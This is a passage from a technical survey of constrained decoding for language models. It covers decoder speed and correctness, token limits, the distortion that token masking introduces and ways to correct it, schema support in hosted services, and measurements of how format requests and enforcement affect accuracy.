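Li and colleagues removed the remaining tests with a method called PSC. They proved that, for any token, a finite automaton can recognise the stacks on which the token is allowed, by reading the stack as if it were a text. PSC merges the automata for all tokens into one. During generation, this automaton reads the stack once and ends in a state that has a finished mask attached, so the time does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. In August 2026, they reported the following average times per mask for three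 model families, on a single processor thread:

| Decoder | JSON schemas | Java and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| PSC | 2.2–2.3 microseconds | 2.3–2.6 microseconds |
| LLGuidance | 72–73 microseconds | 0.8–1.8 milliseconds |
| GreatGramma | 9–26 milliseconds | 21–43 milliseconds |
| XGrammar | 26–54 milliseconds | 300–649 milliseconds |

With PSC, small models generated text almost as fast as they did without constraints. The choice of decoder matters less for large models, which spend more time computing each token, and more for servers that handle many requests at once. Preparing PSC's tables is quick for simple grammars but can take a long time for complex ones, so Li and colleagues suggest that model developers publish the finished tables.

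How a grammar is written also affects speed. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars that both allow every string of the letters a and b. In the first, a string is either empty or a letter followed by another string. In the second, a string is either a single letter or two strings joined together. Both give the same mask at every step, because the mask depends only on which outputs are allowed. But the second grammar can build a ten-letter string in 4,862 ways. If an engine records all the possible ways, even in compressed form, its work per token grows with the square of the text's length. With the first grammar, the work per token stays constant.

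### Faulty decoders and a machine-checked one

Optimized decoders are easy to get wrong. In tests by Park and colleagues, SynCode blocked valid tokens. XGrammar could not compile the Java grammar, and on Python and Go it either crashed or never finished. XGrammar has since switched to a different parsing method, and in Li and colleagues' tests it handled at least 99.7% of the programs correctly. In those same tests, Formatron rejected a third of valid SQL queries, apparently because it did not accept column aliases (names that a query gives to its columns). LLGuidance could not process the Go grammar because it was too complex. PSC itself failed on up to 0.4% of samples because its lexer, borrowed from GreatGramma, has faults such as mishandling characters that are split across two tokens.

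A separate validator detects when a decoder lets forbidden text through, but not when it blocks allowed text, because the model then writes something else that is valid. If the decoder wrongly blocks aliases, for example, a developer might conclude that the model never uses them.

To rule out both kinds of fault, Bhat and colleagues rewrote GreatGramma's checker in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. They proved that the checker is sound and complete. For every viable prefix and candidate token, it allows the token exactly when some continuation leads to a valid text, and it allows the output to end exactly when the text is already valid.

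While working on the proof, they found a bug in the published method. It concerns symbols such as (ab)\*a, which means any number of "ab" pairs followed by a final "a", so "a" and "aba" match but "ab" does not. The automaton for this pattern moves from its start state to an accepting state on "a", and back to the start state on "b". The published method let the output end in the start state so that empty text would be allowed. But the automaton is also in the start state after "ab", so the decoder would have let the model stop after "ab" too. The corrected version has a separate start state to which the automaton never returns.

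The theorem's most restrictive assumption concerns whitespace. GreatGramma looks only one symbol beyond the current token, which is enough only if any symbol can follow any other. Two numbers in a row would merge into one unless something separates them, so the proof requires a whitespace character that always ends the current symbol and that the parser ignores. A newline does this in the JSON-like language that Bhat and colleagues used as an example. Languages such as Python and YAML, where indentation carries meaning, may not satisfy the assumption. The lexer also always takes the longest symbol it can, so in Java it reads the end of `List<List<T>>` as the operator `>>`, although the parser needs two separate closing brackets. Park and colleagues used a simplified Java grammar that leaves out such types.

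The proof applies to the Lean version of the checker, not to the faster programs that people run. One of the Lean version's searches can take exponential time, because the researchers preferred a clear proof to a fast program. Anyone who wants the guarantee for a new grammar must also supply a lexer and a parser and prove that they meet the proof's assumptions.

### Running out of tokens

Services limit how many tokens an output may have, and completing a viable prefix can take more tokens than the limit allows. Suppose the limit is six tokens, not counting the end token, and a model following the grammar for sums has written "(((". It still needs a number and three closing brackets. That makes four tokens, but only three remain. The output will be invalid even though the grammar allowed every token.

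OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes an older feature, JSON mode, which guarantees only that the output is valid JSON. If the prompt does not ask for JSON, the model may write spaces and line breaks until it reaches the token limit. JSON allows whitespace between symbols, so at every step the text can still be completed as valid JSON.

A higher limit does not always help, because a decoder that checks only viability can keep opening new structures. Before generation, the software in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many tokens each combination of parser state and stack needs to reach a valid ending, for stacks up to a fixed height. The estimate may be too high but is never too low. During generation, the decoder drops any token after which the estimate would exceed the number of tokens left. In the example, it would block the third opening bracket,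 because after two brackets the model needs three more tokens and has four left.

The decoder normally considers only the model's highest-scoring tokens, which might all lead too far from an ending to finish within the limit. It therefore also considers other tokens that the grammar allows next, including the first token of a short ending, and can raise the scores of tokens that lead towards an ending. Collura and colleagues prove that the decoder always returns a valid output if the estimate for the empty text is within the limit. Most of the decoders they compare, including GreatGramma and XGrammar, do not track how many tokens remain.

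*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) guarantees an ending in another way. The decoder always stores one complete, verified ending that fits within the limit. When the model ranks a different token highest, the decoder uses that token only if it can verify a new ending that follows it. Otherwise, it uses the next token of the stored ending. If it has one such ending before it starts, it will always finish. Either method may cut the content short to stay within the limit, so a valid record can still lack something the customer needed.

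### When viability is harder than checking

With the formats discussed so far, a parser can test a prefix about as easily as a finished text, but this is not true of every rule. Suppose the model is writing one of the bit strings from earlier, with the conditions "A or B", "if A, then C" and "not both B and C", and has written 11 so far. No condition has failed yet, since the last two depend on C. But 110 breaks "if A, then C" and 111 breaks "not both B and C", so no valid string starts with 11. A checker that rejects a prefix only after a condition has failed would allow it.

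The only allowed strings are 010 and 101, which are easy to list with three items. With n items and k bits already written, there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ possible endings. A program can check each ending quickly, but it may have to search through a huge number to find one that works.

Deciding whether a prefix can be completed is NP-complete for rules of this kind. The problem is in NP because a correct ending is quick to verify. It is as hard as any problem in NP because the empty prefix can be completed exactly when some string satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such a string exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A decoder with exact masks would solve satisfiability by writing n bits, since it would never choose a bit that made completion impossible. No known method computes exact masks in polynomial time for every formula, and finding one would prove that P equals NP.

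*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) uses a similar construction to prove that finding the most probable allowed output is NP-hard, even if the rule only lists which tokens may appear at each position. This construction puts the formula in the model instead of the rule. The model writes random bits and can end its output only if they satisfy the formula, so an output with nonzero probability exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

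When a rule is hard to check, a developer can use an approximate checker during generation and apply the full rule at the end. *ChopChop* tests the finished string this way, so a mistake about a prefix can lead to a dead end, where the system can back up or start again, but never to an invalid output. Specialised solvers handle many large formulas quickly, although they fail on some. Type rules in program code raise the same difficulty, because a half-written expression may not have a well-typed ending.

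### What hosted services enforce

Customers of a hosted model usually cannot install their own decoder, so they can enforce only what the provider supports. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced that its models would follow a developer's JSON Schema, which the older JSON mode did not guarantee. Anthropic now offers this too. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the service compiles the schema into a grammar and constrains sampling with it, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same method for the commands that a model sends to other software. In late 2026, the two companies document support for different parts of JSON Schema:

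| Constraint | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Field names and types | Yes | Yes |
| Values from a fixed list | Yes | Yes, except for capitalization |
| Minimum and maximum of a number | Yes | No |
| Regular expression for a string | Yes | Simple patterns only |
| Number of items in a list | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Yes | No |
| Optional fields | No, but a field may be null | Yes |

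OpenAI supports fewer of these features for models that customers have fine-tuned. It also limits a schema to 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting.

For the €40 order, the shop could send OpenAI a schema with a maximum refund of 40 to enforce the data rule during generation. Anthropic's service returns an error for such a schema, so the shop would have to check the amount after generation. Both companies require schemas to forbid extra fields, which rules out the misspelled "amuont" from earlier. The history rule still needs a runtime monitor.

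Other services differ in the schema support they offer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supports schemas for answers and tool inputs, including for open-weight models. Databricks' *Structured outputs* excludes regular expressions and references between parts of a schema, on the grounds that simpler schemas give better results. In the forum thread *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a developer quotes Google's warning that Gemini may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and complains that Google gives no exact limit.

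A few interfaces accept grammars as well as schemas. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes custom tools that take free-form text, which developers can restrict with a regular expression or a context-free grammar. Teams that run their own models have the most freedom. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* shows how to combine grammars, regular expressions and free text in one output.

None of these guarantees covers every response. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that an output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches the token limit. In both cases, the response includes a signal that software can check before reading the record. Anthropic also warns that capitalization may differ from the schema. For example, the model may write "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", and the response includes no signal of the mismatch. The company recommends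 ignoring capitalization when comparing such values.

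## How token restriction changes the model's probabilities

Masking, unlike retrying, changes the relative probabilities of the allowed outputs, because the mask depends only on whether a token can lead to an allowed output, not on how likely the model is to reach one. The formula for the exact correction is short, but evaluating it usually takes too much computation, so most methods approximate it.

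### A five-bit example

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, use five-bit strings to show the problem. In their example, only 17 strings are allowed, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability for each bit, each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32, and retrying returns each allowed string with probability 1/17.

With masking, the model can still start with either bit, so it starts with 0 half the time. After a first 0, the mask blocks every 1, so the only possible result is 00000. That string therefore has probability 1/2, which is 8.5 times too high. Each of the other 16 strings has probability 1/32, which is too low.

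A common measure of such a gap is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. In the example, it is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44.

The gap can be as large with real models. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured it for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 allowed outputs, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68. For strings of 16 balanced brackets it was 0.996, so masking and the exact distribution put almost all their probability on different strings. The bracket test is extreme because without a mask the model would write a valid string only about once in ten million tries.

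Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, does not remove the distortion caused by masking. In this method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them in a way that reproduces the large model's distribution exactly. Nie and colleagues prove that when a mask is added, the procedure instead reproduces the masked distribution, including its distortion.

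The distortion matters most to people who rely on how often each output appears, for example to generate varied test inputs or to estimate confidence from the share of outputs that agree.

### The exact correction

Let h(x) be the completion probability of a prefix x, which is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from x, ends in an allowed output. For the empty prefix, h is the pass rate p. The aim is to find the probability that the next token is v, given the prefix x and given that the finished output will be allowed. By the definition of conditional probability, this is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the second:

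P(v | x, allowed) = P(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x).

The correction multiplies the model's own probability for each token by the completion probability h after that token and divides by h before it. In the five-bit example, h is 17/32 at the start. After a 0, the model must pick four more zeros, so h is 1/16, and after a 1, every continuation is valid, so h is 1.

| First bit | Model | Completion probability | Masking | Exact correction |
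|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16/17 |

When the token probabilities are multiplied over a whole output, all the completion probabilities cancel except the first, p, which stays in the denominator, and the last, which is 1. The output s therefore has probability μ(s)/p, the same as with retrying. Alpay and Senturk identify the formula as a Doob h-transform, a standard tool in probability theory for conditioning a random process on a future event.

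They also prove that masking is exact at a given step only if h is the same after every allowed token. If the largest value of h is Γ times the smallest, masking shifts the probabilities at that step by a total variation distance of at most √(½ ln Γ). For example, when the values differ by no more than 2%, the shift is at most 0.10.

The exact distribution is not always the one a developer wants, as a small example from Alpay and Senturk shows, adapted here to the shop. The format allows only two outputs, "refund" and "hold". The model starts with "refund" 60% of the time and "hold" 40% of the time. It then stops, as the format requires, in 10% of cases after "refund" but only 1% after "hold", because after "hold" it nearly always adds an explanation, which the format forbids. Masking produces "hold" 40% of the time, while the exact correction, like retrying, produces it 0.004/0.064, or about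 6%, of the time.

The exact method nearly eliminates "hold" actions because the model usually explains them and the format has no place for an explanation. Masking stays closer to how often the model chose each action. The two differ because the exact method preserves the probabilities of complete strings, which reflect the model's formatting habits as well as its decisions. Adding an explanation field to the format would remove much of this conflict.

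### Why the correction is hard to compute

To compute h for a prefix, a program must add up the probabilities of all the allowed completions of that prefix. There are usually too many to list, and this can be true even when the rule is simple. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) point out in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* that even conditioning on a sentence ending in "dog" means going through every sentence that ends with that word.

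*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* proves that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. The proof reuses the model that writes random bits, one for each of the m variables, and checks them against a formula. The model ends its output immediately if the bits satisfy the formula, and writes one filler token first if they don't.

The rule requires only that the output end right after the m bits. The probability that the model follows it is the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2ᵐ. The earlier formula for three returned items has two solutions among eight bit strings, so the probability is 1/4. Anyone who could compute that probability could multiply it by eight to get the number of solutions.

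Computing the pass rate is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, which is #P-hard. Counting solutions is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, because if you know the count, you also know whether a solution exists.

Nie and colleagues prove that computing h is also #P-hard when the difficulty is in the rule instead of the model. In their model, the probability of each token doesn't depend on the tokens before it, but the rule can be any context-free grammar. Computing h is hard because it would also give the number of strings the grammar generates.

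These worst-case results show that no fast method can compute exact values for every model and every rule, unless counting solutions turns out to be easy. They do not show that a typical request is hard, since in a model trained on ordinary text, the ending of a refund record is unlikely to depend on solving a logical puzzle. When an estimate is enough, a thousand trial outputs give a pass rate to within about three percentage points.

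Retrying draws from the exact distribution without requiring anyone to know p. In the five-bit example, it takes 1.9 tries on average. When p is tiny, however, retrying takes too long, and estimates of h have to be extremely precise. Nie and colleagues show that if each estimate is off by at most δ and the average completion probability under masking is H, the error at that step is at most δ/(H − δ). When H is one in ten million, an estimation error of one in a million makes this guarantee useless.

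### Models and rules that allow an exact answer

Some combinations of rule and model are easy to handle. If the rule fixes only how the output begins, the software writes that beginning and lets the model continue. *Hidden Biases* also describes a larger class, in which a finite automaton expresses the rule and the model has a limited number of internal states. One example is a simple Markov model, where the next word depends only on the previous one. For this class, a program can compute h backwards from the end, once for each combination of model state and automaton state instead of once for each possible text.

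The program in the five-bit example works this way and never lists the strings. After a 0, h is 1 when all five bits are written, 1/2 when one bit remains, and 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 when two, three and four remain. A modern language model has no such small set of states, because its next token can depend on the entire text so far.

Exact correction is also feasible when the list of allowed outputs is short. For JSON formats with up to 2,000 allowed strings, Nie and colleagues had the model score every string and used the scores to compute exact corrections, which removed all distortion except rounding error. A shop whose assistant chooses among a few hundred fixed records could do the same.

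### Exact steps in a diffusion model

Diffusion language models allow another partial solution. They start with a row of blanks, predict all positions at once, keep some of the predictions and repeat. Within one step, the predictions for different positions are independent, so masking each position separately can still produce invalid output. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) illustrates this with two-character numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the mask must allow a full stop in either position, but independent choices can then produce "..".

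Independence also makes exact sampling feasible, because there is no model state to track within the step. Dang and Ermon combine the model's predictions with a finite automaton and compute the completion probabilities backwards, as in the five-bit example. Doing this one position at a time more than doubled the running time, so they repeatedly split the text in half and process the pieces in parallel. On 200 function-calling tasks, this version raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 67.5% to 79.2% and took 4% more time than unconstrained generation.

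A deterministic automaton for SQL would have been exponentially large, so a nondeterministic one was used, in which several paths can accept the same string. The outputs are still valid, but strings with more accepting paths get extra weight, so the sampling probabilities are only approximately correct.

A series of exact steps does not guarantee an exact result. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-token example. The sequence must be any number of a's followed by at least one b, and the last token is already b. The model fills in the middle position, then the first. At the start, it gives a and b equal probability in both positions.

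If the middle token is `a`, the first must also be `a`, which has probability 0.5. If the middle token is `b`, any first token works. An exact step therefore picks `a` for the middle with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 1/3. But once the middle `a` is in place, the model raises the probability that the first token is `a` to 0.9. Using 0.9 instead of 0.5, the correct probability of picking `a` for the middle would have been 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 9/19.

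The step used a prediction that the next step replaced. The TWISTER method generates several outputs in parallel and reweights each one by the ratio of the new prediction to the old one, here 0.9/0.5. This corrects the odds to 9 to 10, but each additional output needs its own run of the model.

### Learning from earlier samples

For ordinary language models, one family of approximations improves its estimates of h as it generates. Adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp) starts by setting h to 1 for every viable prefix, which is the same as masking. After each output, it lowers the estimates by the probability that the model gave to the blocked tokens. In the five-bit example, half the probability is lost at each of four steps, so after one sample of 00000 the estimate for a leading 0 falls to 1/16, which is exact.

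Practical grammars have far more branches. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and can get worse along the way. On the SQLite test scripts, where retrying almost never succeeded, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the exact distribution than those from masking. On a full SQL grammar, Özgü and colleagues waited about 84 minutes for a single output.

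*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) instead speeds up retrying. It records invalid prefixes and avoids them in later tries. Since it removes only outputs that would have failed, the allowed outputs keep their exact relative probabilities. In a small trial by Özgü and colleagues, the method still rejected 44 to 62% of its attempts.

### Revising a finished output

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a valid output and repeatedly proposes a replacement. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use masking to generate both the starting output and the replacements, so every candidate is valid. In the simplest version, which generates each proposal from scratch, the software divides the model's probability for each output by its probability under masking. If the new output has a higher ratio than the current one, the software accepts it. Otherwise, the software accepts it with a probability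 equal to the new ratio divided by the current ratio. The unknown pass rate p would appear in both ratios, so it cancels and the software doesn't have to compute it.

In the five-bit example, the ratio is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every other allowed string. The software always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move back with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.10 after three proposals, and is within 0.001 of 1/17 after ten.

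The tests used Llama-3.1-8B with grammars for formulas, program conditions and sentence structure. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, which is zero when they match. After ten proposals, generating each proposal from scratch had reduced the divergence about fivefold compared with masking. Two versions that kept part of the old output reduced it by factors of 2.1 and 2.4. Each output requires up to ten further generations.

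They also used the outputs as starting points for fuzzing, in which software feeds a program many varied inputs to find bugs. Starting from a hundred SQLite scripts generated with masking, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the program's branches, compared with 29.9% for ASAp and 33.7% for the best Markov chain version. But the versions closest to the exact distribution did not reach the most branches. The best one was more likely to rewrite from places where the model was uncertain, which may have produced more useful variants of the same script.

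### Running several outputs in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many partial outputs at once, called particles. After each token, it multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, so particles with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to be dropped. With 1,000 particles in the five-bit example, about 500 start with 0. Their weight is halved at each of the next four steps, so about 59 of the final 1,000 particles start with 0, or 1 in 17.

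With few particles, reweighting can fail by chance. If there are only two, both start with 0 a quarter of the time, and reweighting cannot then recover a string that starts with 1. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore improve the choice of tokens itself. They train a hidden Markov model, a simple model with a fixed number of states, to imitate the language model. Combined with a finite automaton, it can estimate h for every candidate token. With such estimates, only about one particle in 17 in the example would start with 0.

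On function calls, SQL and sentences with required keywords, the method needed far fewer particles than masking to approach the exact distribution. The hidden Markov model may be only a crude approximation of the language model, but the particle weights correct for its errors. A developer has to train a hidden Markov model for each language model, and the rule has to be expressible as a finite automaton.

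Computing the mask for every particle also takes time. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) avoids checking the whole vocabulary by drawing a token, checking only that one, and drawing again if the rule forbids it. The method also estimates the correction factor that sequential Monte Carlo uses as a weight.

Ahmed and colleagues reweight complete outputs instead of partial ones. They sample a sentence from the model without applying the rule, then approximate the model near that sentence by treating each word as independent of changes to the others. The approximation is simple enough that they can condition it exactly on the rule. They then draw valid sentences from it and weight them by their probability under the original model.

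The weights can also reflect whether a partial output is likely to have the right meaning, as in the system described in *Making AI-generated code more accurate in any language* (Zewe, 2025). With this system, a small open model wrote more accurate Python than a specialised commercial model more than twice its size. Because the system added information about meaning, the result does not show how much correcting the probabilities helped on its own.

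### Corrections read from the parser

Özgü and colleagues estimate h in advance, once per grammar. Their tool, SHIM, uses the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token, all of which a constrained decoder already has. To train it, they generate 1,000 outputs from the language model without constraints, recording these three items at every token and whether the finished output was valid. They then fit a small statistical model to predict validity from the three items. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction. It never unblocks a token, so outputs remain valid even when the prediction is poor.

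On 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, with Mistral 7B, the averages were:

| Method | KL divergence from the exact distribution | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM with the candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression version was faster than masking, probably because it avoided choices that force a long ending. It did worse than masking on two of the 14 grammars and on one of four SQL queries, the only one that combined two tables. SHIM cannot distinguish situations that leave the parser in the same state, even when the model would continue them differently.

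SHIM also needs valid outputs to learn from, but 1,000 training outputs for the SQLite scripts would contain only about four. The measurements cover only valid outputs that the model produced unaided, so they provide little evidence about grammars for which it almost never produces any.

An estimate that needs even less computation looks one token ahead and adds up the probabilities of the tokens the grammar would allow next. In Nie and colleagues' test on brackets, this reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.359 and slowed generation by less than 1%. On some JSON formats, it made the distortion worse.

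### Training the model to suit the grammar

A developer can train the model to prefer allowed outputs rather than correct each output. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari et al., 2026) gives an example of how correction can go wrong. A model would describe a success as "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both words. It picks the best remaining word, "real", and continues with "disaster". The training aims to make it start with "major", which leads to "major success".

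For each training input, the model samples three outputs under the grammar. Beam search, which keeps several promising partial outputs and returns the most probable result, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output by how probable it is given the input and how probable the input is given the output. The second measure penalises vague outputs that would fit almost any input. Training then makes outputs with above-average scores more likely. This training needs no correct answers written by people.

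Tuccio and colleagues tested three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation into written sign-language labels, topic classification and finding names in text. On a 100-point scale, training improved results by an average of 9.8 points over always taking the highest-scoring allowed token. It raised the smallest model's translation score from 34.2 to 57.0. Sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles scored only 23.6 on that task and used about ten times as much computation per output.

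Training did not always give the best score. On topic classification with the smallest model, weighting ten samples scored 44.2 points, compared with 40.0 for the trained model. On finding names with the largest model, beam search without training scored 85.7, compared with 78.7 for the trained model.

These scores measure the quality of answers. GrammarRL is not designed to reproduce the original model's probabilities, so it is a poor fit for someone who needs them. A developer also has to repeat the training whenever the grammar changes. Tuccio and colleagues suggest combining GrammarRL with sampling methods. A trained model could propose the candidates, so fewer would be needed to approximate the exact distribution.

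## Asking for a format in the prompt compared with enforcing it

Many developers skip constrained decoding and describe the format in the prompt. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the model complies and whether enforcement makes the answers worse. Researchers have argued about the effect on answers since 2024. Much of their disagreement comes from differences in what they changed in each experiment and which answers they counted as correct.

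### How often models comply

In August 2026, Verma measured how often nine models broke a schema given only in the prompt. The rates below are shares of all attempts, including retries.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 3.5–5.3% | Identifier breaks the required pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text too long |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier breaks the required pattern |
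| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text too long |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Returns the schema instead of data |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Formatting marks around the record |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Formatting marks around the record |

A newer model is not always more compliant. Sonnet 5 often wrapped its records in marks that Sonnet 4.6 never used in 502 attempts. Stripping the marks would cut Sonnet 5's failure rate to 9.6%, but Haiku 4.5 would still fail 44.2% of the time, mostly because its fields were too long.

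Compliance depends on the schema as well as the model. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma raised the length limits and rechecked the same 178 outputs, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. One GPT-5.6 version failed 5.3% of Verma's checks but complied on 98.8% of 2,761 requests in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), where the API received the schema without strictly enforcing it.

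Most models do well with less demanding schemas. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract records from 5,000 short texts. The median model complied with the schema 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 complied 99.97% of the time. On 115 long meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4's rate was only 86.9%. The researchers' company has a model in the ranking.

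Long outputs cause the most trouble. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, turned PDF documents into records. For sports results, which had 12 fields nested six levels deep, 90% of the records were valid. For research papers, the schema had only 16 fields, but each paper could list more than a hundred citations, and 39% of the records were valid. No model produced a valid record for financial reports, which had 369 fields.

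Enforcement usually helps in such cases. On Singh and colleagues' transcripts, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 86.0% to 95.6% but lowered GPT-5.4's from 86.9% to 80.8%. The limit of 2,048 tokens per output may be one reason for the drop.

### Separating the request from the enforcement

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started the argument about accuracy when it reported that models reasoned less accurately inside a JSON schema than in free text. Many researchers blamed the token mask and looked for better decoders. Others, including dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, objected that the comparisons were unfair. Comparing free text with enforced JSON changes both the prompt and the decoder, so it cannot show which one causes any loss in accuracy.

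In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They used six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four models available only through an API. The models solved competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, first in free text and then in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For each format, the researchers ran prompts that only requested it, then ran the same prompts with enforcement. They gave credit for a correct answer even if its format was wrong.

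| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change when requested | Change when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
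| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Both columns show changes in percentage points relative to free text. For the open-weight models, a request that included the grammar and worked examples lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to cause the effect. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, with a small average loss in accuracy.

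The average hides some larger costs. On maths problems in JSON, SmolLM3 lost 11.9 points from the request and 22.8 with enforcement.

One reason the request itself lowers accuracy may be that it changes how much the model writes. The median formatted answer was 162 tokens shorter than the free-text one. Where the length changed most, more than 40% of the answers that had been right in free text became wrong. This is only a correlation, but the pattern was nearly identical with and without enforcement, which suggests that the mask did not cause it.

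Asking for a format in the prompt barely hurt the performance of three newer API models, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok mostly did better on logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues suggest that the template led them to work through the clues more reliably. When the format was enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy rose slightly with JSON but fell from 88.9% to 29.5% with XML. With XML, it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating.

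The XML grammar was also stricter than necessary. It banned the characters < and > inside the reasoning, so a model could not write an inequality in the usual way. The ban cannot be the whole explanation, because the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other formats.

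### Why a correct mask cannot lower the chance of an allowed answer

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) proves that masking cannot make a right answer less likely if the mask allows that answer, and if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask.

Suppose the answer s has n tokens. At step i, let Zᵢ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows. Masking divides their probabilities by Zᵢ. The probability of the whole answer becomes

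μ(s) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

Each Zᵢ is at most 1, so the result is at least μ(s). If the model begins a correct record with 60% probability and some forbidden text with 20%, blocking that text raises the probability of beginning the correct record to 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If several answers are correct and the mask allows them all, none of them becomes less likely.

This is compatible with the distortion described earlier, because the product of the Zᵢ differs from string to string. In the five-bit example, masking makes only 00000 more likely, while retrying raises the probability of every allowed string by the same factor. If the right answer is one of the other allowed strings, masking is no worse than a single unconstrained try but worse than retrying until an output passes.

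The same formula applies to a whole output, including any reasoning inside it, as long as the mask allows that output. So for a fixed prompt, a correct mask can lower accuracy only if the system would otherwise accept some outputs the mask forbids, instead of counting them all as wrong.

For example, suppose a shop uses a model to work out how much it owes a customer. Without a mask, 60% of the model's outputs explain the reasoning and reach the right amount, 10% are bare records with the right amount, and 30% are bare records with the wrong amount. With a mask that allows only bare records, 25% of outputs are right. The mask raises accuracy from 10% to 25% if the shop's software can read only records, but lowers it from 70% to 25% if an employee could also read the explanations.

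Nguyen and colleagues give a real example of this conflict. Many models put formatting marks around JSON. If a scorer accepts this formatting but the mask blocks it, the mask excludes correct answers and the proof no longer applies. In another test, they asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only synonyms such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

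The formula also limits how much masking can raise or lower accuracy. Every allowed output keeps at least its old probability, so masking can only reassign the probability of forbidden outputs. If 2% of a model's outputs are invalid, a correct mask can change accuracy by at most two percentage points, under any definition of a right answer. At temperature zero, a valid output should not change, because each of its tokens already ranks first and the mask removes none of them.

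### Testing the proof against measurements

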